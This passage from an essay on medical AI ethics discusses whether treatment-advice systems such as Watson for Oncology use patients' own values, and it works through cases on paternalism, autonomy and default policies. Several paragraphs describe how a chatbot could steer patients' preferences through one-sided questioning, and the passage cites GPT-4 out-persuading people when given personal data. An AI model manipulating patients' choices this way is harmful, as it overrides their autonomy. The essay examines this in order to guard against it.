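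### Two reasons to use the patient's own values

One reason to use a patient's own values is that she has a right to decide what happens to her. Another is that she usually knows best what is good for her. Her right to decide is a reason to follow her values even if she is mistaken, whereas her knowledge is a reason to follow them only when she is in a position to judge. The difference matters in four kinds of cases.

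A patient may be misinformed, for example about whether chemotherapy could cure her. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, which overrides a person who is poorly informed or has a reduced capacity to decide, from hard paternalism, which overrides a person who is competent and informed. Neither is usually needed when a patient is misinformed, because the adviser can correct the mistake and ask again what she wants.

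A patient who refuses treatment may be depressed. Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says in Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that depression is quite prevalent in some cancers, and that people tend to change their minds about wanting to die once doctors treat the symptoms. Depression can make a patient a poor judge of her future without taking away her capacity to decide, so she may still have the right to refuse treatment. Treating the depression first avoids this conflict if there is time. If there isn't, doctors disagree about what to do. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* reports that when the duty to protect autonomy conflicted with the duty to prevent imminent harm, 47% of clinicians emphasised autonomy and 53% emphasised preventing harm. The answers of 14 language models were also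 split.

Family pressure can keep a patient from stating her own preference. She may know exactly what she wants but say something else because her son is in the room, so the adviser should ask her alone. A wish to spare her family, however, is part of her own trade-off, for example if she would give up some months of life so that her husband doesn't have to nurse her.

Finally, a patient may be wrong about how she will adapt. If knowledge were all that mattered, an adviser with a better forecast could act on that forecast instead of her stated preference. But a competent patient who has heard the evidence has the right to decide, so the adviser may not override her.

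A patient's right to decide does not obviously include a right to advice that reflects her values. She can still refuse a recommendation based on the public's average trade-off between length and quality of life. Philosophers have argued about whether this freedom to refuse is enough, mostly using the example of a program that IBM developed for cancer doctors.

### Watson for Oncology and machine paternalism

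Watson for Oncology, trained by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, took details of a patient's cancer from her medical record and searched more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). According to the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, quoted by Di Nucci and colleagues, Watson ranked the options by disease-free survival statistics. Doctors could look up the side effects, but the ranking did not depend on how much a patient minded them.

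*Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the term *machine paternalism* for the danger that such a system brings back "doctor knows best" by relying on its programmers' values instead of the patient's. It describes Watson as ranking treatments by length of life, which is slightly simplified because Watson used disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A treatment could therefore rank highly by delaying a relapse without lengthening life. Under either measure, the ranking would not reflect the priorities of a patient who cared most about comfort.

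McDougall objected that the values behind the ranking were not the patient's, and that nothing in the system encouraged doctors or patients to notice that the ranking involved values. She called for *value-flexible* AI, which would let each patient's values determine the order of the options.

Early tests of Watson compared its recommendations with doctors' choices, so they could not have detected whether it gave survival more weight than patients do. If doctors give survival more weight than their patients do, a program that copies them perfectly will do the same. In an Indian study, the treatment that oncologists preferred was among Watson's green or amber options for 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers. In a Thai study, the overall figure was 83%, and some of the disagreement arose because local doctors preferred non-American guidelines for some cancers.

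TechTarget reports that a major hospital ended its work with Watson's cancer system and that other hospitals later left Watson Health. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the unit's data and analytics assets to an investment firm, according to AIwire's *IBM Sells Watson Health Assets to Francisco Partners* (2022). The argument about Watson applies equally to a chatbot that recommends a treatment without asking what the patient wants.

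### Replies to the demand for value-flexible AI

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that patients' values could come too late even before AI, since human doctors can also pressure patients and frame their choices. *Unlikely Storyteller*, from April 2026, supports this. It found that clinicians took patients' preferences into account in 15.0% of their replies, compared with 20.6% for AI without special instructions. A prompt asking the AI for a more narrative style raised its figure to 54.2%. The usual human practice is therefore a low standard, and developers can do better with fairly simple changes, though even the prompted AI ignored preferences in nearly half of its replies.

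Di Nucci also thinks that machine learning is well suited to personal recommendations, and better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of a patient's values. This is close to McDougall's view. In her reply to him, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall says that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

Their real disagreement is about advice. Di Nucci argues that Watson only gives evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient decide. He thinks respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in producing the advice. He worries that including her point of view could make the advice opaque and "not purely medical", which is hard to reconcile with his hope that such systems will personalise care. Watson's ranking was not purely medical to begin with. As *AI and the need for justification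 (to the patient)* points out, chemotherapy regimens can differ in how they balance longevity against comfort, so calling one "recommended" already involves a value judgement. Purely medical advice would only list the likely results of each treatment.

His worry about opacity is fair, though. An oncologist who sees "B recommended" needs to know whether the reason is the tumour or something the patient said. The system can show the medical estimates first and then, separately, how the recommendation follows from those estimates and the patient's answer.

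The distinction between advice and decisions also matters less if people tend to follow the advice. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, cites a study of mammogram readings in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, although the most experienced overruled them more often. Patients know much less about cancer than radiologists do about mammograms, so they are unlikely to be better at spotting bad advice.

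Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute more precise using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy. They argue that the way Watson presents results may affect *decisional* autonomy, roughly the ability to decide in the light of one's own values, while the way it produces knowledge may affect *practical* autonomy, the ability to act on the decision. For example, a woman may be certain that she wants the gentlest treatment but be unable to act on this if the system has learned only which treatments prevent relapse.

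Debrabander and Mertes propose measuring a system's effect on autonomy by *value-congruence*, or how well patients' choices match their values. This would be a better test than agreement with oncologists, who might share the system's bias. But a program can improve the match by telling people which option to pick, a weakness also found in trials of decision aids.

Gerdes defends pre-ranked lists of treatments. A patient who gets treatments in random order would have to ask her doctor to compare them pair by pair. Five treatments make ten pairs, and the effort could exhaust her before she has thought about what she wants. A ranking makes the choice manageable, and Gerdes suggests that it can reflect what a rational person would consider in their best interest. This works when one treatment is simply better, but not when one offers more time and another better health, because rational people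 disagree about which matters more. Chandak and colleagues note that medicine has no single correct weighting of its values.

An AI can shorten the list of options without settling that disagreement. Suppose the invented patient also has an option C, with the same impairment and treatment burden as A but only five years of life. Anyone who considers life with the impairment worth living would prefer A, so the AI can set C aside. The choice between A and B still depends on her own trade-off, so the AI should leave both on the list.

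### Patients who have not made up their minds

Even a value-flexible system needs patients to have values it can apply, but many patients have never considered how many months of life they would give up to keep their voice or the use of their legs. They form an answer during the conversation, so the adviser helps create the preference it is then supposed to follow.

To study communication styles, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, asked GPT-4 to write conversations between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. They used Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's four models of the doctor's role. A *paternalistic* doctor decides what is best. An *informative* doctor supplies facts and leaves the choice to the patient. An *interpretive* doctor helps her work out what she values, and a *deliberative* doctor also argues that some values are worthier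 than others. Although the tumour was the same, the paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, while the deliberative doctor recommended removing only the tumour, followed by radiation.

In the interpretive conversation, the patient says her children are her priority and she wants to keep working. The doctor asks how she feels about chemotherapy, given that it might disrupt her daily life and work, and she replies that the side effects worry her. The doctor concludes that she would rather avoid chemotherapy. In the published extracts, nobody discusses whether chemotherapy might give her more years with her children. The conversation shows how a one-sided question can produce a preference that looks like the patient's own, though it is not evidence about real patients, because GPT-4 wrote both the doctor's and the patient's lines.

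Zohny and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was better than human debaters at changing people's minds, especially when it had personal information about them. A medical adviser needs personal information to give useful advice, and that information would also make it more persuasive.

Steering is also hard to detect. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* considers comparing the choices of patients who had an AI's help with the choices of those who did not. A difference might mean the AI had pushed patients towards one option, or that it had helped them understand what they wanted. A more informative experiment would give every patient an AI and randomly vary whether it presented the longer life or the healthier life first. If the two groups chose differently, better understanding could not explain the difference.

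One reply to the objection is that human doctors shape preferences too, but that doesn't settle which kinds of shaping are acceptable. A more helpful reply is that a patient without a ready trade-off still has values. She may know that she wants to see her daughter finish school and that she hates depending on other people. These facts favour some answers over others. If she would reach the same answer whichever option the adviser described first, it is reasonable to call the answer hers.

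A medical AI can reduce its influence on a patient's choice by showing her what people with different priorities would choose, for instance someone who wants as much time as possible and someone who would give up a quarter of that time for better health. If she sees both before she states her own preference, she is less likely to mistake either for the normal choice. If she wants a recommendation before she has said anything about her values, the AI should state the assumption behind it. It might say that it assumes she wants the longest life and that its advice would change if she doesn't.

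The AI should also avoid pressuring the patient. It can raise an important fact that she has overlooked, but repeatedly returning to the subject with nothing new to add wears her down. Doctors who follow the deliberative model try to change patients' values, and some patients may want that from a doctor they have known for years. But a chatbot that did the same would push a great many people in the same direction.

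Never challenging patients also has a drawback. Zohny and colleagues worry that people will choose a conversational style that reinforces their assumptions. They suggest an AI that plays devil's advocate, which seems compatible with not pressing patients as long as they ask for it and can end it.

### Five policies and three hard cases

An AI developer could have the model use the public's average trade-off, use the average among patients with the condition, predict what the individual patient wants, ask the patient, or give no recommendation. The table shows how each of these five policies would work for a newly paralysed man who wants to stop treatment, an 85-year-old woman whose doctor has offered her chemotherapy, and an unconscious man who has left no instructions.

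| Policy | Newly paralysed man | 85-year-old woman | Unconscious man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public average | May favour stopping treatment | Same advice to everyone with her prognosis | Gives an answer, perhaps from people who misjudge disability |
| Patient-group average | Favours continuing | Same advice to everyone with her prognosis | Leaves out patients who died or cannot answer |
| Prediction | Relies on what he thought before the injury | Unnecessary, since she can answer | Useful if he left relevant evidence |
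| Asking the patient | Favours stopping, at least for now | Works well | Impossible |
| No recommendation | Leaves him alone with his fear | Fails her if she wants advice | Treatment probably continues |

Suppose the first man lost the use of his arms and legs three weeks ago and needs a ventilator. He says he would rather die and asks whether he should have the ventilator switched off. Most people with such injuries in the American survey described earlier were glad to be alive. Brendel says it is natural for an injury like this to overwhelm someone's ability to cope, and that some people report a better quality of life a year later than they had before. She contrasts them with people who have long lived with a progressive illness such as ALS and often sense when they have reached their limit.

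The adviser has a reason to suggest waiting that doesn't depend on any group's average values. If the man continues treatment now, he can still stop later, but he can't undo his death. Waiting may still mean months that he finds unbearable, and suggesting it with no end date would in effect ignore his refusal. His doctors should agree an end date with him, treat any depression and arrange for him to meet people with similar injuries. If he is competent and still wants to stop, the fact that most survivors are glad to be alive is not a reason to overrule him. A chatbot should not handle this case alone, because someone has to assess his capacity to decide.

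The 85-year-old can expect to live about ten months without chemotherapy and twelve months with it, but treatment would spoil the first five. If a month of treatment is worth a fraction *q* of an ordinary month to her, chemotherapy gives her the equivalent of 7 + 5*q* ordinary months, so it is worth having only if *q* is above 0.6. Advice based on an average *q* of 0.5 would steer every patient like her away from chemotherapy, and an average of 0.7 would steer them all towards it. Most very old patients in the hospital studies would give up hardly any of their remaining time for better health, but a few would give up nearly all of it, so advice based on either average would be wrong for many people.

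She can answer for herself, and the AI should ask her about these months rather than about an abstract utility. The timing could matter more to her than the total. If her first great-grandchild is due in three months, she may refuse chemotherapy even if her *q* is 0.7, because the bad months come first. If she asks what she should do, the AI could give her conditional advice, recommending chemotherapy if she would find most of those five months worth having, and otherwise not. Refusing to recommend anything would not help her decide.

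An unconscious man has a severe brain injury, no family and less than a 5% chance of survival. Brendel says such a prognosis is not enough to tell us what we ought to do. She expects AI to help with the prognosis but is less optimistic about using language models to work out what somebody would have wanted. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a warning from the ethics committee of Italy's society for anaesthesia and intensive care that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish. A prediction of the unconscious man's wishes would help only if he had once answered careful questions about life support.

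Without such answers, his doctors need a default, because leaving him on the ventilator is also a decision. The insurance argument fails when a patient can speak for herself, but it is much stronger here because anyone could end up in his position, and nobody in it could correct the adviser. The public therefore has a good claim to set the default, provided researchers let people hear from survivors of similar injuries and then ask what they would want for themselves with this prognosis. Brendel suggests that a society could make such rules explicit and apply them "unless you tell us otherwise". People would need to know about the rule, and whether saving money was one of the reasons for it, while they could still opt out.
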